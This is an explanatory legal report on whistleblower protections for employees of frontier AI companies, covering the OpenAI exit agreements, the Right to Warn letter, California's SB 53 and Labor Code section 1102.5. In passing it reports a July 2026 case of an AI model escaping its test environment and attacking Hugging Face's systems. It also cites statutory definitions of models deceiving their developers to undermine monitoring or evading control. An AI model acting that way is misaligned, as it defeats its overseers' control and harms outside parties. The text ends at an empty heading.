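# Whistleblower protections for AI company employees: anti-retaliation rules, anonymous reporting channels and civil penalties

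## What keeps AI company employees from reporting safety concerns?

Whistleblower protections forbid employers from punishing workers for reporting wrongdoing or danger. *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* explains that they are a form of employment law, so they govern how a company treats its staff, not what it may build. They matter most at the few companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, because employees there run the safety tests and see the results before anyone outside does. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, expect insiders to remain a key source of information for governments, no matter how good official sources become.

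Most American employees work at will, which means their employer can fire them at any time for any reason the law does not forbid. Whistleblower statutes add to the forbidden reasons. Where no statute applies, courts typically still won't let a company fire someone for a reason that violates a clearly established public policy. This rule sometimes protects employees who report a danger. According to *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, an explainer from the legal research institute LawAI, it is often hard to predict whether it will protect a particular employee, even with a lawyer's help.

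Retaliation means dismissal, demotion or other harm that an employer does to an employee because of a report. Outsiders can rarely tell whether the report was the reason. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), an opinion piece by advocates of stronger laws, cites a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said that her concerns had played no part and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Most of her colleagues could not know which account was true, so any who had concerns of their own had a reason to keep quiet even if OpenAI's account was the true one.

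Employees can report a concern in three ways. Internal disclosure goes to someone within the company, such as a manager, the legal department or the board. External disclosure goes to an authority, such as a regulator or a state attorney general, and public disclosure goes to the press or the general public. The first two are protected much more readily under American law. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis of a pending federal bill, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) describe the result as an all-or-nothing choice in which employees either stay inside the official channels, even when those plainly do not work, or go public and lose all protection.

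An employer that retaliates may owe both damages and a civil penalty. Damages compensate the employee for what she lost, such as pay. A civil penalty is a sum that a statute sets for the violation itself. If a company unlawfully fires an engineer who finds an equally good job the next day, her damages may be very small, but the penalty stays the same.

### The OpenAI exit agreements

The case that drew legislators' attention to the subject concerned employees who were leaving OpenAI voluntarily and the shares they had already earned.

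Like many technology companies, OpenAI pays its staff partly in equity that vests, or becomes the employee's own, on a schedule. Employees tend to think of vested equity as money they already have. In May 2024 Vox (2024) published documents including a termination letter that gave departing OpenAI staff 60 days to sign a release of claims if they wanted to keep their vested equity. The accompanying papers contained a nondisclosure agreement and a non-disparagement clause, which is a promise not to criticise the company, with no end date. The clause covered even criticism based on public facts, and acknowledging that the agreement existed was a breach, according to Futurism, which quoted Vox's first report. The stated consideration (the thing of value that makes a promise binding) was the equity that employees already had, so they received nothing new for signing.

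In two cases that Vox reviewed, the papers expired after seven days. One employee asked for another week and was told that the company required a signature within seven days. Another asked for two more weeks and was told that not signing "could impact your equity". Most employees gave in and signed. When one former employee refused and hired a lawyer, OpenAI stopped talking about cancelling his units and told him instead that without a signature he could not take part in future tender offers, the occasional sales in which shareholders of a private company can turn their shares into cash. Shares he could never sell would be worth little to him, so this threat was nearly as serious as cancellation, but OpenAI could still truthfully say that it had taken nothing back.

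Daniel Kokotajlo also received the standard papers. He had joined OpenAI in 2022 to forecast AI progress, had urged its chief executive, Sam Altman, to "pivot to safety", and resigned in April 2024 after concluding that little had changed. He declined to sign the papers and was prepared to lose all his vested equity. In a New York Times interview that the NZ Herald republished, he said the equity was worth roughly $1.7 million and made up the vast majority of his net worth. Sayidali and colleagues put the sum at nearly $2 million.

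Altman apologised publicly on 18 May 2024, a day after Vox's first report. He wrote that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known of the provision allowing this. On 22 May Vox published the documents. They included the April 2023 incorporation papers of the company that held the equity, which Altman had signed. Those papers let OpenAI reduce a dismissed employee's vested holding to zero at its "sole and absolute discretion". OpenAI did not answer when Vox asked how this fitted with Altman's statement. On 23 May it wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed the exit papers. According to a CNBC report carried by NBC Los Angeles, OpenAI also dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former staff from it, except where the promise was mutual.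 That exception is presumably why Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) refers to a majority of past employees rather than all of them.

The documents show threats, not an actual cancellation, and OpenAI has always maintained that there never was one. The threats were enough to get most people to sign. Press coverage ended the practice within a week, without a ruling from any court or regulator. Bullock and Arnold conclude that the company's promise did not change the law, which had left OpenAI free to propose such terms and would let any other AI company propose similar ones.

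### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen people published an open letter to AI companies, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). Eleven were current or former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. The signers who still worked at these companies mostly withheld their names. All four current OpenAI employees were among the six anonymous signers, and of the seven who gave their names, only Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind still worked at the company he might offend.

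The signers asked the companies for four commitments. The first was not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and not to punish such criticism by hindering a vested economic benefit, which plainly refers to the exit papers. The second was to set up a verifiably anonymous process for staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. The third was to support a culture of open criticism, in which staff may also speak to the public as long as they protect trade secrets. The fourth was not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. The signers conceded that once an adequate anonymous process existed, employees should use it before going public.

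These were requests for voluntary promises, though Kokotajlo's group also wanted legislation, and lawyers for the OpenAI whistleblowers wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission as well. OpenAI replied that it already had ways for employees to raise concerns, including an anonymous hotline. Some readers thought the letter lacked specifics. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that Kokotajlo had made only one specific complaint in the press, about a Microsoft product test, and that Microsoft denied it. It suggested that the signers' agreements might have forbidden them to say more. Outsiders cannot tell from silence alone whether employees have little to report or are afraid to speak.

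### Dangerous but legal

In the letter's most influential sentence, Hilton and colleagues wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections are insufficient "because they focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

Most frontier AI developers have their headquarters in California. The state's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, is strong, but it protects workers only when they report a violation of a federal, state or local law, whether to an agency or inside the company. LawAI imagines a model that, after a little jailbreaking (prompting that gets round its safeguards), gives extremely effective help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. The company releases it anyway, and an employee who tested it takes the results to the government. Section 1102.5 does not protect her unless the release broke some law.

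Bullock and Arnold describe a case where the law is less clear. A routine evaluation finds that a new model can plan and carry out cyberattacks that would cripple critical infrastructure. Under pressure from competitors, the company adds safeguards that its own staff think anyone could get around, releases the model, and misrepresents the test results in public. Bullock and Arnold write that an inventive prosecutor might find a workable charge after a disaster, but nobody could be sure beforehand that the company had broken the law. The false statement probably gives an employee a stronger legal basis for reporting than the danger does, since companies that mislead investors or customers can break existing laws. Her legal basis would be weaker if the company published its results honestly and still released the model.

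So before she reports, the employee has to answer a question of legal classification that specialists would argue about. New technology makes this harder. Bullock and Arnold give the example of Napster, a 1999 music-sharing service whose legality was unclear at first. By the time courts had ruled on it, successors with slightly different technology had appeared, and the Supreme Court did not rule on those until 2005.

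In July 2026, an OpenAI model undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sayidali and colleagues find it unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and warned a government body. SB 53, California's frontier AI act, in force since January 2026, covers some warnings of danger even when no law has been broken. A few other states have laws that do the same, but each law has its own threshold.

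The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to a person who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if the purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An employee who reports alarming test results that don't suggest a violation may therefore risk a lawsuit as well as her job.

### Contracts, pay, visas and the next job

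In 2024, OpenAI retreated on the agreements employees sign when they leave. Employees also sign confidentiality agreements when they join, and few read them with a future disclosure in mind. American law generally lets adults sign away their rights. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce such an agreement against a genuine whistleblower, but an employee learns whether a court will do so only at the end of a lawsuit. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of Congress, which found that sweeping agreements discourage reports even when they are unenforceable, because employees do not know this.

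Employees who report concerns may also risk losing unvested equity, which normally lapses when the job ends, even without an unusual contract. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures for Anthropic's engineers that put median total pay at about $557,000 a year, of which 44 to 57 per cent is equity. That is roughly $245,000 to $320,000 in equity a year, and a grant covers several years. It is unsettled whether a court would make a company replace unvested equity lost through an unlawful dismissal. Even vested equity can be impossible to sell while the company controls who may sell and when. A former OpenAI researcher named Ho told Fortune (2026) that he was stressed about his locked-up shares, a "huge proportion of my net worth". He had no safety dispute with the company and suspected that most of his former colleagues did not think much about the issue, though they might if they were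 considering reporting a concern.

Foreign staff who lose their jobs may also lose the right to stay in the United States. Many researchers at frontier companies hold H-1B, O-1 or L-1 visas, which depend on an employer's continued sponsorship. Losing the job can mean uprooting a family and losing years of progress towards permanent residence. Back pay after a successful claim does not undo this harm, because the person may already have had to leave the country. Gitau and colleagues do not say how many employees this affects.

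The fear of not finding another job is the least well documented deterrent. Only a few companies train frontier models, their staff know one another, and each has secrets that it would not want a known discloser to see. In a letter to a Senate committee that Senator Chuck Grassley's office publicised in June 2025, 22 organisations did name professional repercussions among the things that deter employees. However, skilled AI researchers are in great demand. Ho was getting a lot of interest in a company he had founded the day before. But he had left without accusing anyone, so his case is little evidence of how people who do make accusations fare in the job market.

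### What employers can fairly ask

Some confidentiality clauses serve a legitimate purpose, such as protecting trade secrets. A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. An AI company's most important trade secrets are its models' weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model. LawAI points out that if the law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could obtain a rival's weights by hiring one employee who had access to them. Secrecy can also protect the public. A detailed public account of how a model helps with weapons could help someone build them, and a hostile state that obtained stolen weights would have the model without its safeguards.

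Reports can also be wrong or malicious. An employee usually sees one part of a company and may not know that another team has dealt with the problem. Kokotajlo's complaint about Microsoft was partly second-hand. He said he had been told that the company tested a new model in India without the approval of a joint safety board. The New York Times published his claim along with Microsoft's denial, and readers had no way to tell which was true. Bullock and Arnold worry that disgruntled employees could use an overly broad law to take technical secrets to a competitor.

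These interests affect how employees should disclose concerns much more than whether disclosure should be protected at all. A confidential report to a regulator puts few secrets at risk, and the regulator can check a mistaken claim before it harms anyone. Most proposals, including the Right to Warn letter, therefore have employees use official channels first. The case for public disclosure then depends on whether those channels work.

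### Which kinds of law apply

No single statute covers AI employees in the United States. Several kinds of law overlap:

- General state whistleblower laws protect employees in every industry, and California's is the most important for AI companies.
- State laws on frontier AI, such as SB 53, contain protections for this industry in particular.
- Federal statutes protect reports on certain subjects, such as securities fraud or workplace safety, and Congress has bills before it that would add AI.
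- Court-made rules limit dismissals that offend public policy.
- Contract and trade secret law determine what an employee may disclose, and to whom.
- The European Union and the United Kingdom have general whistleblower laws of their own, which matter for staff who work there.

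## Whom does California's SB 53 protect, and for reporting what?

SB 53 protects warnings about dangers that break no law, but only from certain staff and only when the possible harm is very large.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom approved on 29 September 2025, adds rules that bear on whistleblowers to the state's Business and Professions Code and Labor Code. The Business and Professions Code provisions require AI developers to publish safety documents and report serious incidents, and forbid them from misleading the public about the most serious risks. The Labor Code provisions, sections 1107 to 1107.2, bar those developers from silencing or punishing employees who report them.

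Section 1107.1(a) protects an employee who meets four conditions. She must work for a frontier developer, hold a job that makes her a covered employee, and report to someone on a short list of recipients. She must also have reasonable cause to believe that her information shows either a danger of the required kind or a violation of the act. She is protected even if she turns out to be wrong, as long as the facts she knew supported her belief.

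### Which companies the act covers

A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose AI model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a company can pass the threshold by further training a model it already has. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. The ban on retaliation applies to all frontier developers, but only large ones must run an anonymous reporting channel.

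Companies seldom publish how much computing power they use, so outsiders can check their revenue more easily. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted two publicly known frontier developers on 26 January 2026, OpenAI and xAI, and classed only OpenAI as large. That count may well be out of date. A company remains a frontier developer once it has trained a frontier model, so the list can easily grow but is hardly able to shrink, and the revenue test for large developers starts afresh every January.

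Google DeepMind's absence from the list can't be due to revenue, because its parent company, Alphabet, earns far more than $500 million a year. It was presumably left out for lack of public evidence about its computing. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on 11 September, called Anthropic a frontier model developer but did not compare its computing or revenue with the thresholds.

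The act does not create a register of developers. An employee who works on training may know that her company has passed 10^26 operations even if nobody outside does, but a colleague in another department may have to guess. Large frontier developers must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how they manage catastrophic risks, so a company that publishes one and cites SB 53 as the reason has largely acknowledged that the act applies to it. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature each year on whether to update the definitions. It has to consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify that a company is covered.

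### Which employees count as covered

A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The Labor Code lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone accesses, alters or takes a model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death, injury, or damage to or loss of property.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
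- Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
- A model uses deception to undermine its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The Business and Professions Code has its own version of this list, which determines what companies must report to the state. That version leaves out thefts of model weights that cause only property damage. So an engineer who guards against such a theft may be a covered employee even though the company would not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident.

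The scope of the definition is unclear. LawAI describes a broad reading that covers a substantial share of a company's staff, including anyone with some responsibility for information security, and a narrow one that covers only the safety team, or only its members who deal with catastrophic risks. It thinks most employees whose work relates to AI safety in some way are probably covered. Courts must interpret the act liberally to achieve its purposes, which supports the broad reading. However, the drafting history supports the narrow one, because earlier versions of the bill protected employees in general, and the change to "covered employee" would have achieved little if the term included almost everyone.

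Contractors, board members and volunteers are not employees, so section 1107.1 does not protect them. LawAI adds that the Labor Code governs only employment under California law, which leaves out many staff in other states and countries.

### Which dangers they can report

A covered employee can report a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" if it stems from a catastrophic risk that her company's activities create. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the company's development, storage, use or deployment of a model will materially contribute to a disaster of a certain size. More than 50 people must be killed or seriously injured, or the damage to or loss of property must exceed $1 billion. All of this harm has to arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of three things:

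- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It acts with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, and its conduct is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The act excludes risk from information that is publicly available in substantially similar form outside an AI model of this kind, from lawful activity of the federal government, and from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. Under section 1107.2, a loss of equity value is not property damage, so a predicted collapse in the company's share price does not count toward the billion-dollar threshold.

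An employee who reports a purely financial risk may not be protected, even if the damage would exceed the billion-dollar threshold. If a model could steal $2 billion from banks without human direction, that would meet the definition of a catastrophic risk. But the employee must also reasonably believe that there is a danger to public health or safety, and a theft may not endanger either. A court would have to decide whether financial harm on that scale counts as such a danger.

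Section 1107.1 also fails to protect employees who warn of some dangers that it is their job to prevent. An employee is covered if her job is to prevent critical safety incidents, which include loss of control of a model that kills one person. But if she warns beforehand that one person could die, she is not protected, because her warning is not about a catastrophic risk. LawAI notes that this is true even of warnings inside the company.

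The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows how the size threshold works. An AI model left its test environment and attacked another company's systems, which fits the descriptions of an unsupervised cyberattack and of a model evading control. But an employee who had foreseen only that would have had no reason to expect 50 casualties or a danger to public health. To be protected, she would have needed some reason to think that the next escape could be far more harmful.

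### Violations of the act

Covered employees can also report violations of SB 53's transparency rules, with no minimum number of casualties. Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Large frontier developers must also follow their own published frameworks.

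These rules make the legal question easier for many employees. In Bullock and Arnold's example, a company misrepresents its cyberattack tests. If the results concerned a catastrophic risk, this would now violate SB 53. If a company's framework commits it to a particular test before release, an employee who sees the company skip the test can report that without estimating how many people might die. Employees these rules don't cover can still report violations under section 1102.5, the general whistleblower law.

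### Who can receive a report

Section 1107.1(a) lists four recipients of employees' reports: the Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, and another covered employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem. A covered employee may also use the Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline.

Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, objects that the act does not specify whether it means the Attorney General of California or of the United States. This probably matters little in practice, because the hotline belongs to California's Attorney General, the act has that office review these reports, and the U.S. Attorney General is a federal authority anyway. LawAI and Luskin both consider it unclear whether members of Congress are a federal authority. Luskin points out that the Sarbanes-Oxley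 Act, the federal law on corporate fraud, protects disclosures to members of Congress. A court could take SB 53's silence on Congress as a sign that California's legislators did not intend the same protection.

The list also limits whom an employee can report to inside the company. Section 1107.1(a) may not protect her if she takes her concern to a company lawyer who is neither above her nor a covered employee. A teammate who has no authority to investigate is not on the list either.

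The list omits the Office of Emergency Services, although companies must send their incident reports there and any member of the public may report an incident to it. LawAI calls this unusual. An employee who reports a violation of law to the office can rely on section 1102.5, since the office is a government agency, but one who reports a danger that involves no violation cannot. The list also omits foreign regulators. Ganz and Koch point out in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* that the European Union's AI Office has opened its own whistleblowing channel, which American employees might prefer if no American office has comparable expertise. They cite a survey by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which Koch founded, in which no respondent was confident that the government would understand and act on their concerns. They do not say how many people responded, so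 the result is weak evidence about AI employees in general.

SB 53 does not list the press or the public among the recipients of protected reports. LawAI notes that the act does not explicitly protect public disclosure even when danger is imminent. The Right to Warn letter asked for a right to go public as a last resort, but SB 53 contains no such right. An employee whose report to the Attorney General goes unanswered therefore has no right under section 1107.1 to take it to a journalist.

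### Contracts, policies and notices

A frontier developer may not make, adopt, enforce or enter into any rule, policy or contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report. Because the ban includes enforcement, a company would break the law by invoking even an agreement signed before 2026 against a protected report. Section 1107.1(b) also forbids contracts that prevent covered employees from making disclosures protected under section 1102.5.

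Under these rules, OpenAI could not have used the non-disparagement clause in its 2024 exit papers to stop a covered employee from writing to the Attorney General about a catastrophic risk, but it could still have used the clause to stop her from criticising the company in public. The act does not specify whether former employees count as covered employees. A court might also have to decide whether a contract "prevents" a report if it makes reporting very expensive without forbidding it, for instance by tying equity to silence.

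Frontier developers must give covered employees clear notice of their rights. They can do this by displaying a notice in every workplace, giving new covered employees an equivalent notice and periodically sending one to all covered employees who work remotely. Or they can send all covered employees a written notice at least once a year and make sure they all receive and acknowledge it.

If a company uses the second method and sends notices only to covered employees, it has to decide who they are. Employees can then learn something about their own status that they couldn't learn from a poster. An employee who received a notice would have good evidence that the company considered her covered, while one who didn't would learn, before reporting anything, that the company might dispute her status.

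### Five examples

Suppose that five people work in California, at or for a large frontier developer.

A safety evaluator finds that a new model can guide an untrained person through producing a dangerous pathogen, and she tells the Attorney General before the model's release. She is clearly a covered employee because her job is to assess this risk, and the Attorney General is clearly a proper recipient. The danger fits the definition's description of weapons assistance. A court would have to decide whether her test results gave her reasonable cause to believe that more than 50 people could die or be seriously injured. The company might argue that the model only repeated information available in textbooks, and she would want to show that it combined the information in a way textbooks do not.

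An information-security engineer discovers that hundreds of people could copy the model's weights without being noticed. Whether he is covered depends on the unsettled reading of "responsible for". The Labor Code's definition of a critical safety incident favors coverage because it includes thefts that cause only property loss. The content of his report is a bigger problem, because a theft by human hackers does not involve the model doing any of the three listed things, even if the stolen weights are worth billions. He would have to explain what the thieves could do with the model, such as build a weapon. It would be much easier to compare the company's security with its published framework, which must describe how the company protects unreleased weights. If the company is not doing what it promised, he can report a violation, and section 1102.5 protects him even if he is not a covered employee.

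A product manager might learn that her company will release a model that its safety team considers dangerous. If her job is to plan features and launch dates, section 1107.1 probably does not protect her if she reports the danger. She might be covered if she also helps decide whether the safety results are good enough for release, because that could count as managing risk. A court would have to decide whether coverage depends on her formal job description or her actual work. If she knows that the company has lied about the test results, she can report the lie as a violation under the general law.

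A contract red-teamer attacks the model to find harmful behaviour before the public does. She may know more about its dangers than most employees do, but SB 53 does not protect her, and its ban on restrictive contracts does not apply to her confidentiality agreement. Her best argument would be that she is really an employee. LawAI thinks a contractor who works full-time for one company over a long period could argue this, and Ganz and Koch think a good lawyer could argue for covering certain contractors. A red-teamer who comes in for two weeks or is employed by a separate testing firm would have a much weaker case. Legislators deliberately removed contractors from the bill, which would not help either of them.

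Another evaluator, whose job makes her a covered employee, fears that a model's failure would kill 40 people. If she is certain of that number and that nobody else would be seriously hurt, her warning falls short of the threshold of more than 50 people. But an accident that kills 40 people will often seriously injure many more, and the natural reading of the statute counts the dead and seriously injured together. Her estimate is also likely to be uncertain. If 40 is her best guess, there may be a sizeable chance of more than 50, and the definition refers to a "material risk" of exceeding the threshold, not to the expected number. A court would have to decide how large a chance is material. She would be wise to record the full range of her estimate rather than a single figure.

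### How the bill narrowed during 2025

SB 53 followed an earlier bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. He then convened a group of experts, who noted in a June 2025 report that conduct at AI companies may pose a clear risk without breaking any existing law. They suggested that legislators consider broader whistleblower protections, some of which SB 53 already contained by then.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 8 April, describes a bill that protected all employees of the companies it covered. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for 16 July, describes a wider version that also covered contractors and barred developers from using contracts to silence outside firms that assess catastrophic risk, or those firms' employees.

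| | April 2025 | July 2025 | As enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | All employees | Employees and contractors, with a separate ban on gagging outside safety firms | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Human casualties | More than 100 | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| How the harm arises | No single-incident rule | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct | A single incident |
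| Cyberattacks | Any | Those a model conducts or assists | Those without meaningful human oversight |
| Forbidden restrictions | Rules and policies | Rules, policies and contracts | Rules, policies and contracts |

Some changes widened the protections and others narrowed them. Legislators added contracts to the forbidden restrictions between April and July, and later halved the casualty threshold. The California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a floor analysis of the 2 September version, gives the threshold as 50 and still describes contractors as protected, but they had lost their protection by 5 September. The Assembly committee wrote on 11 September that legislators had narrowed the bill to address its opponents' concerns. Its list of changes includes the removal of contractors but not the restriction to staff responsible for safety risks, which excluded many more people at each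 company, unless this falls under the general item "narrowing and refining various definitions".

Legislators also added the requirement of a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety. Under the July version of the bill, an employee needed only reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities posed a catastrophic risk.

### Is the scope too narrow?

Ganz and Koch think the act puts too much responsibility for reporting danger on individual employees. Large developers must summarise their risk assessments, but they generally have no duty to tell the state about a specific danger they discover before it causes harm. A covered employee may then be the only person who can tell the government with legal protection, so it is more important that she can recognise which dangers the act protects her for reporting.

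The casualty threshold makes reporting difficult. LawAI calls it unprecedented and worries that employees will keep quiet because they cannot calculate the harm from a novel technology. Luskin argues that the act's definitions make it nearly unusable for whistleblowers. She says they would have to show more than a good-faith belief or concern, which departs from ordinary whistleblower law. LawAI considers the "reasonable cause to believe" standard generally friendly to whistleblowers and already familiar in California. The statute supports LawAI here, since employees do not have to prove that the catastrophe would have happened. But they do need facts that support a belief in a catastrophe large enough to meet the threshold, and early warning signs often won't be enough.

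The single-incident rule excludes some harms much larger than the threshold. LawAI gives the example of a model that threatens hundreds of lives through separate channels and at different times. Each death might belong to a different incident, so the danger might never count as catastrophic. The act also excludes cyberattacks that a human directs, however large, unless the model evades someone's control in the process. Luskin also criticises the exclusion of lawful federal activity, citing the nuclear tests in Nevada, which were lawful but harmed people's health.

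Limiting protection to employees whose job is to assess these risks may produce better-informed reports, as LawAI accepts, because they can judge the risks best. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, argued that even the narrower concept of catastrophic risk was vague and left too much for whistleblowers and regulators to interpret. It feared that responsible companies would face investigations over hypothetical harms and might move their work out of California. Some of its objections in the September floor analysis addressed wording that legislators had already replaced, including a threshold of $100 million in computing costs.

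But vague wording is also a problem for employees, who risk their jobs if they misread it. A mistaken report does not make the company liable. Section 1107.1 bars the company from punishing the employee, and the Attorney General can disregard a report without merit.

The case for excluding public disclosure from SB 53's protections is stronger than the case for excluding contractors. SB 53 exempts employees' reports from California's public records law because, according to the legislature's findings, they may contain information that could threaten public safety. That risk does not justify excluding contractors, because a red-teamer's confidential report to the Attorney General exposes no more secrets than an employee's report of the same test.

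## How does SB 53 fit with California's general whistleblower law?

Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, California's general whistleblower law, still protects many of the employees whom section 1107.1 leaves out if they report a violation of law. SB 53 expanded what they can report by legally requiring several things that AI companies used to do voluntarily.

### What section 1102.5 protects

Section 1102.5 applies to private and public employers in every industry. As enacted in 1984, it protected only employees who reported to a government or law enforcement agency. In 2003, after the Enron and WorldCom frauds, the legislature added protection for employees who refuse to take part in illegal activity, and in 2013 it added protection for reports inside a company. Liu (2023) recounts this history and quotes the main rule in full in the California Supreme Court's opinion in *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower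 v. Kolla's, Inc.*

That rule protects an employee who has reasonable cause to believe that her information discloses a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule. Her employer may not retaliate against her for disclosing it to an agency, to a person with authority over her, or to another employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the violation, or for giving it to a public body holding an inquiry.

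Section 1102.5 also forbids retaliation against an employee whom the employer suspects of reporting or expects to report. If a company receives an anonymous complaint about a violation and fires the wrong engineer for it, the engineer has a good argument under that section even though he reported nothing.

An employee does not lose protection because reporting is part of the job. In *Han v. Pfizer*, the company argued that a compliance employee's reports of suspected violations were not protected because finding such risks was his job. The court rejected that argument, according to the National Law Review.

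An engineer can also refuse to write a safety summary that she knows to be false. The refusal clause covers only activities that would break the law. Unlike the reporting clause, it does not mention reasonable cause, so an employee who may be mistaken about the law takes a greater risk by refusing than by reporting. Section 1107.1 has no refusal clause, so a safety researcher who refuses to help release a dangerous model has no protection under either section if the release is lawful.

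SB 53 leaves out contract red-teamers, and Section 1102.5 does not help them either. The California Supreme Court has confirmed that the Labor Code's whistleblower protections cover only employees, according to Borkenheim's *Courts Clarify California Whistleblower Law*. Section 1102.5 also generally does not protect warnings about dangers that break no law. Employees can report unsafe working conditions, according to *Whistleblower Protection Act*, a staff notice from the California state university CSUDH, but that concerns their own safety.

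A less obvious gap in section 1102.5 is that it does not protect employees who reveal trade secrets, according to LegalFina's summary of the law, *Section § 1101*. At an AI company, the evidence of a violation may well be in documents full of trade secrets. The federal immunity for confidential disclosures to officials can protect the employee from a trade secret lawsuit, but it does not stop her employer from firing her. Section 1107.1 has no trade secret exception, which gives covered employees an advantage when they have to show an agency technical evidence.

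### How wrong an employee can be

Manuel Contreras thought his employer, Green Thumb Produce, was violating California's Equal Pay Act by paying him less than coworkers who did similar work. He had misunderstood the act, which forbids pay differences based on gender, race or ethnicity, and none of these explained his lower pay. A jury awarded him more than $182,000, but the trial judge set aside the verdict on his whistleblower claim. The Court of Appeal reversed that decision in 2025. It held that Contreras, who had a tenth-grade education, had reasonable cause for his belief, according to a summary in the National Law Review.

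Manatt's *Reasonable—But Incorrect—Belief Can Support Whistleblower Claim in California* quotes the court as saying that an employee need not prove an actual violation. The employee's suspicion must still have some legal foundation, and it cannot rest on a law that does not exist.

This helps employees who misread SB 53. Suppose an engineer reports her company for failing to tell the state about an escaped model, but the escape injured nobody and did not count as a critical safety incident. She was wrong about a real statute, much as Contreras was. But a court might be less forgiving of someone who had helped write the company's incident policy.

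The belief must also concern a violation. Liu writes that the standard excludes disagreements over discretionary decisions and policy choices. If a company's framework lets it decide how many tests to run, an employee who thinks it should have run twice as many has this kind of disagreement, even if her reasons are good.

Employers may also deny that the employee believed anything illegal had happened. In *Vatalaro v. County of Sacramento*, a California Court of Appeal case, the county made that argument against Cynthia Vatalaro, who had reported that she was working below her job classification. An AI company employee could more easily answer this argument if her report had named the duty she thought the company had broken.

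### How SB 53 creates violations to report

Before 2026, a company that skipped a safety test it had publicly promised did not break the law by that alone, though it might have misled customers or investors. SB 53 now requires large developers to follow their frameworks, so skipping a test promised in one violates a state statute. Section 1102.5 therefore protects any employee who reports the violation, even an accountant with no responsibility for safety.

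Section 1107.1(j) preserves the right of employees who are not "covered employees" to report violations of SB 53 under California's general whistleblower law.

Employees can also report breaches of some less prominent duties in the act, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full. All frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they deploy a new model. Large developers must also give reasons within 30 days for any material change to their frameworks, and regularly send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their frameworks.

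How much an employee can report depends partly on what her company has promised. SB 53 requires a company's framework to address ten subjects, including security and the use of outside evaluators, but mostly lets the company decide what to do about them. An employee can easily tell when her company breaks a promise to run a particular test before every release, but if it promised "appropriate" testing, she may have only a disagreement over policy. The company can also weaken a promise by changing the framework and publishing its reasons. SB 53 gives companies some incentive to write vague frameworks, though a vague framework may look bad to customers and regulators.

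The duty to report incidents also helps employees because, as LawAI points out, an employee who may disclose her company's failure to report an incident can, in effect, report the incident itself. She needs reasonable cause to believe the company missed its deadline, which may be hard to establish because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. LawAI expects this to encourage companies to tell staff when they file incident reports, since employees who don't know may go to the Attorney General unnecessarily.

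However, this protection usually comes late because most kinds of critical safety incident involve harm that has already happened. An employee who wants to warn about a danger that breaks no law before anyone is hurt will usually need section 1107.1.

### One false statement and two employees

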